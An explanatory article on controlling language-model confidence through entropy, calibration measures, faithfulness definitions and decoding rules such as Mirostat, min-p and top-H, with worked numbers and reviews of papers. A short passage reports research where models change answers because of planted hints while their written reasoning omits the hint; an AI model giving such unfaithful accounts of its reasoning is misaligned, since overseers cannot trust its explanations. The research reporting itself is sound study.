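# Keeping a language model's confidence neither too high nor too low while it generates text

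## What confidence and faithfulness mean for a language model

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a decoding rule picks one. Researchers call the model confident when nearly all the probability is on one token and uncertain when it is spread over many. Both can be appropriate, but a model that is too confident for the situation can repeat itself, ignore evidence in its prompt or state a wrong answer without hedging, while one that is too uncertain can drift off topic or make things up.

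Researchers have tried to keep confidence between these extremes by changing the decoding rule, adding penalties to supervised training, controlling randomness during reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and rewarding accurate reports of confidence. They use the word "faithful" to discuss a separate question, whether a reader can rely on the resulting text, but the word has at least three meanings.

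### From logits to a distribution

The network's last layer produces a real number for each vocabulary entry, the logit. A function named softmax turns the logits z₁, z₂ and so on into probabilities that sum to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature. At T = 1 the formula gives the model's own distribution. Raising T above 1 flattens the distribution by shrinking the differences between logits, and lowering it below 1 sharpens the distribution. Temperature doesn't change the order of the logits, so the most likely token stays the same.

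Surprisal measures how unlikely the token actually chosen was: −ln p(token), which is near zero for a favourite and large for a long shot. Entropy describes the whole distribution before any choice:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Entropy equals the average surprisal over many draws. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. Low entropy means high confidence, and entropy reaches its maximum, ln K, when all K tokens are equally likely.

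For example, a model with a vocabulary of four tokens might assign them logits of 4.57, 0, 0 and 0. The exponentials are about 97, 1, 1 and 1, so the probabilities are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. The most likely token has a surprisal of 0.03 nats, and each of the others has a surprisal of 4.61 nats. The entropy is 0.97 × 0.03 + 3 × 0.01 × 4.61, or about 0.17 nats.

| Temperature | Favourite | Each other token | Entropy (nats) | Chance of at least one non-favourite in 100 draws |
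|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9997 | 0.0001 | 0.003 | 3% |
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 95% |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.80 | over 99.9% |
| Four equal options | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.39 | over 99.9% |

For a single distribution like this one, entropy never falls as temperature rises. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves this by showing that the rate at which entropy changes depends on the variance of the logits, which cannot be negative. The guarantee fails for a whole passage, because decoders apply the temperature separately at each step. The paper's counterexample has two binary tokens. The first is 1 with probability 0.51. After a 1, the second token is again close to a coin flip, while after a 0 it is 99% certain. Lowering the temperature makes a 1 more likely as the first token, and the second token is less predictable after a 1. With these numbers, the entropy of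 the two-token sequence rises from about 1.05 nats at temperature 0.5 to about 1.08 at temperature 0.1. Mattei and Loureiro leave open how much this matters in real models, but the effect of temperature on a passage still has to be measured over the whole passage.

### Too sure and too unsure

The best-known symptom of excess certainty is repetition. Under greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, words become more probable each time they recur, until the text loops. *Improving Open-Ended Text Generation via Adaptive Decoding* (2024) reports this even for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 base model. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, also loop. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) found that every open reasoning model it examined looped at low temperature on competition mathematics. One 1.5-billion-parameter model looped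 in 30% of its greedy responses, but its larger teacher model barely looped, so low temperature cannot be the only cause.

Training can also sharpen a distribution without changing the temperature. In entropy collapse, for example, entropy falls to a very low level during reinforcement learning. A very sharp distribution also makes it harder for evidence to change which token is most likely. In the four-token example, a document that supports another token has to raise that token's logit by 4.57 relative to the top token's just to make the two equally likely.

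Too much uncertainty does harm because small risks add up as the model generates text. As the last column of the table shows, a 3% chance of a stray token at each step becomes a 95% chance of at least one in a hundred steps. If that token is a mistake, the model generates every later token from text that contains it. The paper on adaptive decoding describes the result as incoherent and hallucinatory text, with tokens that may be unrelated to what came before. In short factual answers the effect is milder, and the model usually hedges on something it answers the same way every time.

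### Three places to read confidence

Confidence can refer to the next token, to the whole answer, or to what the model writes about its own certainty. Token probabilities, hidden states and repeated samples measure internal confidence. Stated confidence is the words or number in the text that express the model's certainty.

In a multiple-choice test, the answer is a single letter, and the probability of that letter is a usable measure of the model's confidence. Longer answers require combining the probabilities of several tokens. Multiplying them penalises length, so many researchers take the geometric mean instead. Geng, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Confidence Estimation and Calibration in Large Language Models*, list other options, including the lowest token probability in the answer and classifiers that use the network's hidden states. They also note that a token's probability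 can be low because of some property of the language rather than doubt about the answer.

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France and answers "Paris" in 50% of its samples, "It's Paris" in 30% and "The capital of France is Paris" in 20%. The entropy over wordings is 1.03 nats, which looks like doubt, but the entropy over meanings is zero because all three answers mean the same thing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) built a method on this difference in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They sampled ten answers per question, grouped answers that imply each other, and computed the entropy over the groups, called semantic entropy. They scored the method by AUROC, the chance that a wrong answer receives a higher uncertainty score than a right one, where 0.5 is guessing. Across 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy reached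 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings.

The method can group answers incorrectly. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model answered "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others. The method put these in separate groups and flagged a sound answer as unreliable. A more serious limit is that samples can agree on a wrong answer. A model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it in every sample, which gives a semantic entropy of zero, and Farquhar and colleagues say their method does not catch such errors.

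A model generates its stated confidence as text, and nothing in the softmax makes that text agree with the probabilities the model assigns to its answers. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) compared the two on MMLU-Pro, a hard exam with ten options per question. The five main models answered between 16% and 29% of the questions correctly. Their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above the probability they gave their answers. On easier benchmarks, neither measure was consistently better calibrated. All five models have fewer than 8 billion parameters, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about frontier systems.

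The token probability of an answer also depends on the text before it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held each answer and its stated confidence fixed and changed only the text placed before the answer when measuring its token probability. The average token probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally asked for a guess and a probability. The ranking of the answers changed too. The AUROC of token probability (here the chance that a right answer receives higher confidence than a wrong one) rose from 0.568 to 0.757, while that of stated confidence stayed at 0.702. Which signal ranked answers better therefore depended on the prompt, and in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset the reversal was too large to attribute to noise. A claim that a model's stated confidence is more or less trustworthy than its token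 probabilities therefore means little without the prompt used to measure those probabilities.

### Calibration and how to score it

A confidence signal is calibrated when it agrees with accuracy: of the answers given 70% confidence, 70% are right. In symbols, P(correct | confidence = q) = q for every q. No finite set of answers can settle this exactly, so researchers sort answers into bins of similar confidence and compare averages. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, made the resulting summary their main measure, and it has stayed in use since. It is the expected calibration error (ECE):

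ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accuracy in bin m − average confidence in bin m|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and N is the total. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, needs no bins. It is the average of (p − o)², where p is the confidence and o is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both measures. Ten invented answers show how they work:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Sum of squared differences |
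|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 3 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.81 = 0.84 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 2 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.36 = 1.04 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 1 × 0.49 + 1 × 0.09 = 0.58 |

The ECE is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.14. The Brier score is (0.84 + 1.04 + 0.58) / 10 = 0.246.

If every confidence in the table were replaced with 0.6, the overall accuracy, the ECE would drop to zero, but the confidences would no longer help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score would barely change, to 0.24. If the six right answers instead had a confidence of 0.9 and the four wrong ones 0.1, the ECE would be 0.10, worse than for the constant, but the Brier score would improve to 0.01. So a low ECE on its own is weak evidence that a confidence signal is useful. The Brier score reflects both calibration and the ability to separate right answers from wrong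 ones. It is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability.

ECE also depends on choices that are easy to overlook. Geng and colleagues point to the width of the bins. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that normalising the token probabilities differently changed their ECE values by 0.149 on average, which is more than the ECE of the invented table.

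A model can be well calibrated on one confidence signal and badly calibrated on another. In Karmakar and Chatterjee's MMLU-Pro test, the small model Llama-3.2-3B had an ECE of 0.085 on token probabilities and 0.625 on stated confidence. The gap between the two can also depend on the input language. On AfriMMLU, a version of a standard multiple-choice exam in African languages, *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probability, averaged over the African languages. In English, the two ECEs were about equal.

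A base model, which has only learned to predict text, tends to be calibrated on the next token. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) found that base models are often calibrated on meaning as well, when confidence is measured as the share of samples in the largest group of equivalent answers. The paper explains this using the training loss. If a model puts 70% on its top answer to questions where it is right only 60% of the time, shifting some of that probability to other answers would lower the loss. Pretraining should already have made this easy improvement, provided the model can estimate the probabilities of its own answers before it starts to write. Chain-of-thought reasoning (written working before the answer) breaks that condition, and in the paper's experiments it also broke the calibration, as did instruction tuning with reinforcement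 learning. Most deployed chat models have had that kind of tuning, and many write out their reasoning, which is a large part of why methods to correct confidence are needed.

### Two meanings of balance

"Balanced" confidence can mean that entropy stays between fixed lower and upper limits, or that confidence matches accuracy. Papers do not always specify which meaning they use.

Adjusting the temperature can both keep a distribution's entropy within a chosen band and match a model's confidence to its accuracy. Mattei and Loureiro show that, among distributions with a given entropy, the one nearest to the original is the original at some other temperature. They measure nearness by Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. By that measure, tempering returns the entropy to the edge of the band with the smallest change to the distribution. This calculation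 doesn't use correct answers, so to match confidence to accuracy, a developer has to fit the temperature on questions with known answers, usually by minimising the average surprisal of the right ones.

Keeping entropy within a fixed band can conflict with calibration. Suppose a model answers easy four-option questions correctly 99% of the time and assigns a probability of 0.99 to its choice, with the rest split evenly. The model is perfectly calibrated, and its entropy is 0.07 nats. A floor of 0.5 nats would flatten the distribution until the top choice had a probability of only about 0.88. The model would then be underconfident by 11 percentage points, and a sampler would draw one of the other three options 12% of the time instead of 1%. A ceiling can instead make a model overconfident. If a model can only guess among four options, its entropy should be 1.39 nats, which is above a ceiling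 of 1.0.

Calibration can also make a model overconfident. Mattei and Loureiro prove that if a model answers every question in the calibration set correctly, the best-fitting temperature is zero, which makes the model completely certain of its answers. That certainty is correct if the task is deterministic and the model has mastered it. But if the model got everything right only because the set was small, it will be overconfident, so they suggest forbidding temperatures below 1 as a simple guard.

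Keeping a model's entropy within a band is easier to justify when there is no accuracy for its confidence to match. In a story, many words could plausibly come next, and a minimum entropy guards against repetitive loops. For factual answers, a minimum that ignores the question's difficulty causes errors.

### Three kinds of faithfulness

Source faithfulness means that the output contains only what the supplied text supports. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, call any unsupported span a hallucination. They distinguish intrinsic hallucinations, which distort material from the document, from extrinsic ones, which add material from elsewhere. In one of their examples, a model's summary of an article about the London mayoral race placed the election in 2016, which was true but unfaithful because the year wasn't in the article.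 Maynez and colleagues accepted true additions of this sort, but more than 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations in their study were false. The summarisers they tested are long out of date, but the distinction between support and truth still holds.

Confidence faithfulness means that stated confidence matches internal confidence, whether or not the answer is right. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, score a response as

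faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|

over its assertions. Decisiveness is the probability that a reader would give the assertion, judging from the wording alone. Confidence is the share of 20 further samples that do not contradict it. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, illustrate a failure with the question of who pushed Big Bird. The model names Elmo without any hedge, although its samples support Elmo only at the level people express with "possible", roughly 0.40 to 0.55. With a decisiveness of 1 and a confidence of 0.5, the response scores 0.5. Writing "possibly" about an answer that every sample supports would cost the same, since needless hedging counts as unfaithful too. The definition takes repeated samples as the internal measure, and another measure could give another verdict on the same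 sentence.

A model's written reasoning is faithful when it reflects what the answer depended on. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. Reasoning that sounds sensible may still be unfaithful, so researchers test faithfulness by changing the input or the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes.

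One such intervention is to plant a hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) inserted hints into multiple-choice questions for 12 open-weight reasoning models and looked at the cases where a hint changed the answer. The share of these cases in which the written reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. These percentages are less certain than they look, because Young had earlier found that three ways of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 points apart. A model that switches its answer because of a hint and then invents an unrelated justification is unfaithful by this measure, even if the new answer is correct.

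*Breaking the Chain* (2026) changes a model's reasoning to test whether the answer depends on that reasoning. In one task, a model fills in a true-or-false rubric for a student's chemistry answer, then gives a score. A score that follows from the rubric shows only that the two are consistent, since the model may have scored the student's text directly. The researchers therefore flip rubric entries and check whether the score changes accordingly. Jacovi and Goldberg don't expect any explanation to pass every such test, and argue for measuring degrees of faithfulness instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict.

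An output can have any one of these properties and lack the other two. For example, a user might supply an article that gives a bridge's opening year as 1931, both in a photo caption and in the second paragraph, and add, "I think it was 1932."

- **Faithful to the source only.** The model writes that the bridge definitely opened in 1931, citing the second paragraph. Half of its other samples give 1932, so "definitely" is unwarranted. Deleting the second paragraph leaves the answer unchanged, while deleting the caption flips it, so the citation is wrong about what mattered.
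- **Faithful to its confidence only.** The model writes that the bridge certainly opened in 1932 because the steel arrived late. All of its samples give 1932, so "certainly" is accurate. The article supports neither the year nor the story about steel, and without the user's remark the answer reverts to 1931.
- **Faithful to its reasoning only.** The model writes that it is going with the user's 1932, without any doubt. Removing the remark does change the answer, so the explanation is accurate, but the article contradicts the year and half of the samples do too.

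If the article has the wrong date and the bridge really opened in 1932, the only answer faithful to the article is false, and the other answers are true.

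## Decoding rules that hold uncertainty within a band

Changing the decoding rule is the easiest way to control a model's confidence, because it doesn't require retraining the network. Greedy decoding keeps only one partial text, while beam search keeps several, extends each by one token, and retains those with the highest total probability. Sampling draws the next token at random, usually after excluding unlikely ones. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, and top-p (or nucleus) sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to p. Both then rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1.

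### Why likely text loops and random text wanders

The most probable text is often not the best. *Locally Typical Sampling* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) uses a biased coin to explain why. If heads has a probability of 0.6, the single most likely sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, but seeing it would be astonishing because a normal run has about 60. Likewise, in some machine-translation experiments that the paper cites, the most probable output was usually the empty string.

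They say high-probability text is dull because probable words also carry little information. A loop in greedy decoding is the extreme case, because each repetition tells the reader less than the one before. *The Stable Entropy Hypothesis and Entropy-Aware Decoding* (Arora, O'Donnell and colleagues, 2023) includes a greedy continuation of an article about a Michigan highway, in which the western section is renumbered in 1949, the eastern in 1950, the western again in 1951 and the eastern again in 1952.

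Sampling from the whole distribution fails in the opposite way, by making the text too unpredictable. In *Mirostat*, Basu, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020) prompted GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, with a passage about Claude Shannon meeting Alan Turing in 1943. Without truncation, the text soon drifted to Birmingham City Police and an extradition to Bavaria, and its surprisal averaged 6.3 bits per token. A looping sample from the same prompt averaged 1.5 bits. (The paper uses base-2 logarithms, so a token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, or 0.69 nats.)

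### Mirostat: steering by surprisal

Top-k and top-p set how much of the distribution to sample from, but they don't control how surprising the resulting text is. Basu and colleagues generated 900-token texts with the smallest GPT-2 (117 million parameters). With a small k or p, average surprisal fell as the text grew longer and repetition increased, a pattern they call the boredom trap. With a large k or p, surprisal kept rising and the text became incoherent, which they call the confusion trap. Some settings in between avoided both traps, but finding them took trial and error.

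Mirostat sets a target for surprisal and adjusts the truncation after every token to stay near it. The simpler of its two main versions works like this:

1. Choose a target surprisal τ and set the cut-off μ to 2τ.
2. Remove every token with a surprisal above μ, and rescale the rest.
3. Sample a token and record its surprisal S under the original distribution.
4. Replace μ with μ − η(S − τ), where η is a learning rate, and return to step 2.

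Suppose the target is 3.0 bits, the rate is 0.1 and the cut-off is 6.0 bits, which admits tokens with a probability of at least 1/64, or about 1.6%. If the sampler draws a token with a surprisal of 5.0, which is 2.0 above the target, the cut-off drops by 0.1 × 2.0 to 5.8. The next token must then have a probability of at least about 1.8%. If that token has a surprisal of 1.0, the cut-off goes back up to 6.0.

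The version that Basu and colleagues used in their main experiments keeps the k most probable tokens instead of cutting on surprisal directly. To choose k, it assumes that token probabilities follow Zipf's law, under which probability falls as a power of rank. It estimates the exponent from the current distribution and computes k from that. The two versions performed almost identically. A third version, which corrected for the average surprisal of the whole text so far instead of the last token's, controlled surprisal worse.

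Mirostat can only remove unlikely tokens, so it cannot raise surprisal above what the untruncated model produces, which was a little over 5 bits for this GPT-2. Text can also still be repetitive when the target is low. In Mirostat's sample at a target of 1.0, Shannon is repeatedly assigned to the same naval laboratory.

To find a good target, Basu and colleagues asked 43 people to rate 300-token continuations of one passage. Texts with a surprisal of 3 bits scored best for fluency, coherence and overall quality, and more than half of the raters thought a human had written them. But top-p texts with the same surprisal received similar ratings, so the benefit came from the level of surprisal. Mirostat's contribution was to reach that level without a search. The passage's real continuation averaged about 5.3 bits under the same model, so 3 bits should not be taken as the human level.

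### The stable entropy hypothesis

Arora and colleagues set a band on entropy instead of surprisal and based it on human text. They ran a model over real documents and recorded its entropy at each position. The raw values fluctuate because some positions, such as the start of a new sentence, are harder to predict than others, such as the second half of a name. They therefore averaged each value with those from a few preceding steps. Their baseline is the mean of this smoothed entropy across documents. The band, which they call the stable entropy zone, extends 1.5 standard deviations to either side of the baseline and covers about 87% of the smoothed values.

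For GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) on Wikipedia, the baseline was almost flat at roughly 2.9 nats, and the zone was about 2 nats wide. Other combinations of model and text also had flat baselines, but at levels from 2.6 to 3.9 nats, so a developer has to measure the zone separately for each combination.

The hypothesis is that text is better when its smoothed entropy stays mostly inside this zone. Arora and colleagues tested it by continuing Wikipedia paragraphs under many decoding settings and found three strong correlations:

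- The more often entropy left the zone, the lower the quality (−0.92). They measured quality with Mauve, an automatic score of how closely a set of generated texts resembles a set of human ones.
- The more often it fell below the zone, the more the text repeated itself (0.96).
- The more often it rose above the zone, the less coherent the text was (−0.93). Coherence here means word overlap with the real continuation, scored as F1.

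These correlations are limited evidence because the 28 sampling settings include temperatures from 0.001 to 3.0, and nearly any measure of randomness would correlate with quality over a range that wide. They also can't show that keeping entropy in the zone causes better text.

Beam search breaks down on only some tasks. When it continued open-ended text, smoothed entropy was below the zone 59% to 69% of the time. In summarisation and translation, it was below the zone 8% to 15% of the time, and the output was good. A source document leaves fewer reasonable things to write next, but it also keeps supplying new material, which may be why the search doesn't get stuck.

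### Entropy-aware decoding

To test whether the band itself helps, Arora and colleagues built it into a decoder that is greedy by default:

1. Compute the entropy of the next-token distribution and provisionally take the most likely token. For the first few tokens, do nothing else.
2. If entropy is above the band, sample the token instead, with top-k or another standard sampler.
3. If entropy has been below the band for N steps in a row, go back N steps, reject the token chosen there, and take the next-ranked one.
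4. Continue, trying lower-ranked tokens at that point if the text sinks below the band again.

They set N to 5, because a short dip may only mean that the model is finishing a long word. On the Wikipedia task with GPT-2 XL, the results were:

| Decoding rule | Word overlap (F1) | Repetition | Mauve | Share of steps outside the zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.082 | 2.542 | 0.114 | 45% |
| Beam search | 0.094 | 2.664 | 0.138 | 59% |
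| Beam search, no repeated 3-token sequences | 0.102 | 0.666 | 0.476 | 17% |
| Top-k (k = 30) | 0.094 | 0.709 | 0.665 | 15% |
| Typical sampling | 0.076 | 0.507 | 0.697 | 13% |
| Entropy-aware, with typical sampling | 0.090 | 0.696 | 0.688 | 12% |
| The same without going back | 0.092 | 0.773 | 0.652 | 16% |
| Going back only, no sampling | 0.089 | 2.124 | 0.232 | 31% |
| Human text | 1.000 | 0.605 | 1.000 | 14% |

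The new rule took the greedy choice 59% of the time and still avoided most of the repetition. Compared with typical sampling alone, it produced slightly more repetition and a slightly lower Mauve score, but its output overlapped more with the real text. Beam search with a crude ban on repeating any three-token sequence had the highest overlap in the table.

In the ablations, nearly all of the improvement over greedy decoding comes from the upper limit, which makes the decoder sample when the model is unsure. The lower limit alone barely helps, even though low entropy was the best predictor of repetition. With only that limit active, the decoder backtracked 8.9 times per text on average, compared with about 2 for the full method. A greedy decoder seems to enter a new loop soon after backtracking out of one.

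In a dialogue test with BlenderBot, a 90-million-parameter chat model, entropy-aware decoding reached an overlap of 0.125, against 0.112 to 0.118 for the standard rules. Its output contained about half as much repetition as that of greedy decoding, but more than that of plain sampling.

Human judges preferred entropy-aware decoding to typical sampling 57% of the time and to top-k sampling 64% of the time, with 100 samples in each comparison. If each sample counts as one vote, two equally good methods would produce a split at least as uneven as 57 to 43 about one time in five. The 64% preference over top-k sampling is much harder to explain by chance.

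### Locally typical sampling

Typical sampling, the rule from Meister and colleagues that appears in the table, starts from a claim about people: speakers avoid words that carry far more or far less information than the context leads a listener to expect. The expected information is the entropy of the distribution, so the rule ranks tokens by

|surprisal − entropy|

and keeps those with the smallest values until their probabilities add up to a threshold τ. (This τ is a share of probability, not Mirostat's target.)

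The rule can therefore discard the most likely token. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.40 and six others have 0.10 each. The entropy is 1.75 nats. The most likely token has a surprisal of 0.92 nats, which is 0.83 below the entropy, while the others have a surprisal of 2.30, which is only 0.55 above it. With τ = 0.2, the rule keeps two of the six and drops the most likely token. When one token has nearly all the probability, its surprisal is also the closest to the entropy, and the rule behaves like top-p.

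Unlike Mirostat, typical sampling uses the entropy at each step as its target instead of a fixed value. Arora and colleagues point out that when greedy decoding gets stuck in a loop, entropy and surprisal both collapse, so each token's surprisal stays close to the entropy and the loop counts as perfectly typical. But the loop falls outside their own band, which is based on human text.

Meister and colleagues tested story writing with a fine-tuned GPT-2 large. Typical sampling had the highest human rating, 4.15. The other rules scored between 4.09 and 4.13, and human-written stories scored 4.12. These ratings are close, with standard errors of 0.02. The setting with the highest human rating also had the worst Mauve score in the comparison (0.78, against 0.88 to 0.96 for the rest), which is a reason for caution about the Mauve results above.

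### Min-p and the dispute over its evidence

Newer rules replace the fixed target with a cutoff that depends on the model's confidence. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) proposed min-p sampling, which keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the most likely token's. With a fraction of 0.1, the cutoff is 9% when the most likely token has a probability of 90%, and 2% when it has a probability of 20%.

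The min-p paper gives the example of a sentence about refraction in a rainbow, where the most likely next word is "light". At temperature 1, "light" has a probability of 98.3%. At temperature 3 it falls to 34.4%, and top-p also keeps "water", "a" and "moisture" as candidates. Min-p keeps only "light" and "sunlight", but it doesn't undo the effect of the higher temperature. The probability of "sunlight" is 1.3% at temperature 1 and 19.1% at temperature 3 with min-p.

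On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Mistral 7B scored 35.2% with min-p and 36.1% with top-p at temperature 0.7. At temperature 1.5, it scored 18.4% with min-p and 0.7% with top-p. On GPQA, a graduate-level science test with four options per question, the min-p score stayed between 25% and 29% as the temperature rose to 3, while the top-p score fell below 1%. The min-p scores on GPQA are close to the 25% expected from random guessing.

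Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, went through this evidence and rejected most of it:

- The original paper had left out a third of the human ratings, those for sampling with temperature alone. Using all the data in the high-diversity condition, Schaeffer and colleagues ran 12 comparisons between min-p and the other samplers. Min-p won five before correction for multiple tests and one after it.
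- On GSM8K, they gave every truncation rule the same number of settings to try and compared the best scores. Min-p was about level with the others. After a change of prompt format that Nguyen and colleagues had asked for, it came out ahead on 2 of 12 models.
- In the test with a language model as judge, the original paper reported the higher of two scores for min-p and the lower of two for top-p.
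- The paper had claimed that 54,000 GitHub repositories used min-p. The number came from a search for the text "min-p", and Nguyen and colleagues withdrew it.

Nguyen and colleagues added the missing ratings and ran a second human study, which they believe confirms their findings. Schaeffer and colleagues think the second study shows that min-p scores best only in conditions where scores are lower overall.

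Much of this dispute is about the temperature at which to compare samplers. Nguyen and colleagues use the same temperature for all of them, since users often pick a temperature and keep it, while Schaeffer and colleagues use each sampler's best temperature. The revised human ratings fit both accounts. In the high-diversity condition, min-p beats plain sampling on quality by 0.06 points out of 10 at temperature 1 and by 0.74 at temperature 3. The gap at temperature 3 is the only comparison that remained significant after correction. So min-p seems to be useful protection for users who insist on a high temperature, but there is little evidence that it helps anyone else.

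### Top-H: a cap on entropy

Min-p looks only at the favourite, so it treats two distributions with the same peak alike, however different the rest of them may be. Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2025), in *Top-H Decoding*, use the entropy of the whole distribution instead. They want the set of tokens that keeps the most probability while satisfying

H(q) ≤ α H(p)

where p is the model's distribution, q is the truncated and rescaled one, and α is 0.4 by default. They prove that finding the best set is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently. Top-H therefore adds tokens in order of probability and stops just before the entropy would exceed the cap. In a check on 20 prompts, limited to the top 15 tokens, this shortcut kept nearly as much probability as an exhaustive search.

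Two small distributions show how differently the rules cut tokens. The sharp one is the four-token example used earlier to explain temperature, and the spread-out one is the example from typical sampling.

| Rule and setting | Sharp: 0.97 and three at 0.01 | Spread: 0.40 and six at 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Mirostat, cut-off at 6 bits | Favourite only | All seven |
| Typical sampling, τ = 0.2 | Favourite only | Two of the six, without the favourite |
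| Top-p, p = 0.9 | Favourite only | Favourite and five others |
| Min-p, fraction 0.1 | Favourite only | All seven |
| Top-H, α = 0.4 | Favourite and one other | Favourite and one other |

Top-H sets an upper limit on uncertainty that varies with the model's own uncertainty, but it sets no lower limit. If the model is already overconfident, top-H increases its confidence further.

Top-H performs well at high temperatures. With Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 2, it solved 39.4% of GSM8K problems, while min-p solved 13.7%. The paper's abstract credits this 25.63-point gain to creative writing. The min-p baseline in this test is odd, though, because its accuracy rises from 48.9% at temperature 1 to 58.0% at 1.5. The results for Llama 3.3 70B on GPQA are more convincing because they are well above guessing. Top-H scored 51.1% at temperature 1 and 45.3% at temperature 2, while min-p scored 45.8% and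 39.3%.

The human study is weak support because only fourteen PhD students rated stories, and the differences between top-H and min-p were mostly smaller than the reported margins. In the printed table, top-p stories became more coherent and less creative as the temperature rose. This is the reverse of every other result here, so the column labels are probably swapped.

Mirostat did poorly in these comparisons. With a target surprisal of 3, it scored below top-H in all nine settings of a chat benchmark. In the creative-writing test from Nguyen and colleagues, it won only 14% to 17% of comparisons against a baseline, while plain temperature sampling roughly tied with that baseline. The fixed target may be part of the problem. If a newer model's average surprisal is already below the target, the feedback keeps raising the cut-off until it removes no tokens, which makes Mirostat the same as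 plain sampling. But this can't explain why Mirostat scored so far below plain sampling.

The Mirostat, typical-sampling and stable-entropy experiments used GPT-2 and models of its time, which had little or none of the tuning that shapes current chat models. The newest models in the min-p and top-H comparisons, such as Qwen2.5, Phi-3 and Llama 3.3, date from 2024. None of these experiments tested the models of 2025 and 2026. Open reasoning models still loop at low temperature, so the problem remains, but this does not show whether a particular band or cap would still help.

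### Fluent text and faithful text

Nearly all of these tests measure whether text reads well, resembles human writing or reaches a correct answer. Some measures also favour the method by construction. For instance, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues use a text's average log-probability to measure coherence, but a rule that discards unlikely tokens will raise that average whether or not the text is coherent.

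Text that scores well in this way can still plainly contradict its source. According to the prompt about Shannon and Turing, they were in contact for two months in 1943, but in Mirostat's sample at 3 bits, the level that raters liked best, Shannon works with Turing for over eight years. The entropy-aware continuation of the Michigan article escapes the greedy loop by describing a traffic jam in July 1950 that began when three women had a disagreement on the road, which nothing in the printed prompt supports. Entropy measures how many continuations are plausible under the model, and an invented traffic jam can be as plausible as a real one, so a rule has to take the source text itself into account to tell them apart.

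Truncation can also hide a model's uncertainty. If a model is split 60 to 40 between two one-token answers, the entropy is 0.67 nats and top-H's cap is 0.27, so top-H keeps only the first answer. Every sample then gives that answer, and anyone who measures internal confidence by repeated sampling will conclude that the model is certain. The GSM8K scores count correct final answers, so they don't show whether the written steps produced those answers.

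Arora and colleagues hypothesised that a decoder that is greedy most of the time would make fewer factual errors, because earlier work had linked such errors to random sampling. They left testing this to future work. Their method still samples when the model is least sure, which may be when a random choice does the most harm to a factual answer.

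## Using confidence to decide how far to follow a source text

A model with a document in its prompt can answer from the document or from what it learned in training. When the two disagree, the model sometimes answers from its training. In *Trusting Your Evidence*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) gave Meta's LLaMA a text listing Argentina's football World Cup wins as 1978, 1986 and 2022, then asked how many Argentina had won. The model answered "Two", which was correct until December 2022.

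The rules in the previous section use a single distribution, which doesn't show whether the document influenced it. Running the model a second time without the document and comparing the two distributions measures that influence.

### Amplifying what the document changes

Shi and colleagues proposed context-aware decoding (CAD), which computes two sets of logits at every step and samples from

softmax[(1 + α) × logits with the document − α × logits without it]

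At α = 0 this is ordinary decoding. A larger weight α exaggerates whatever the document changed. Here is an invented case with two candidate tokens and a weight of 1:

| Candidate | With the document | Without it | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source's answer | 1.0 | 0 | 2 × 1.0 − 0 = 2.0 |
| Memory's answer | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2 × 1.2 − 1.5 = 0.9 |

The document had already made the source's answer more likely, but another answer was still ahead of it. CAD raises the probability of the source's answer from 45% to 75%, and any weight above about 0.15 would have made it the most likely answer.

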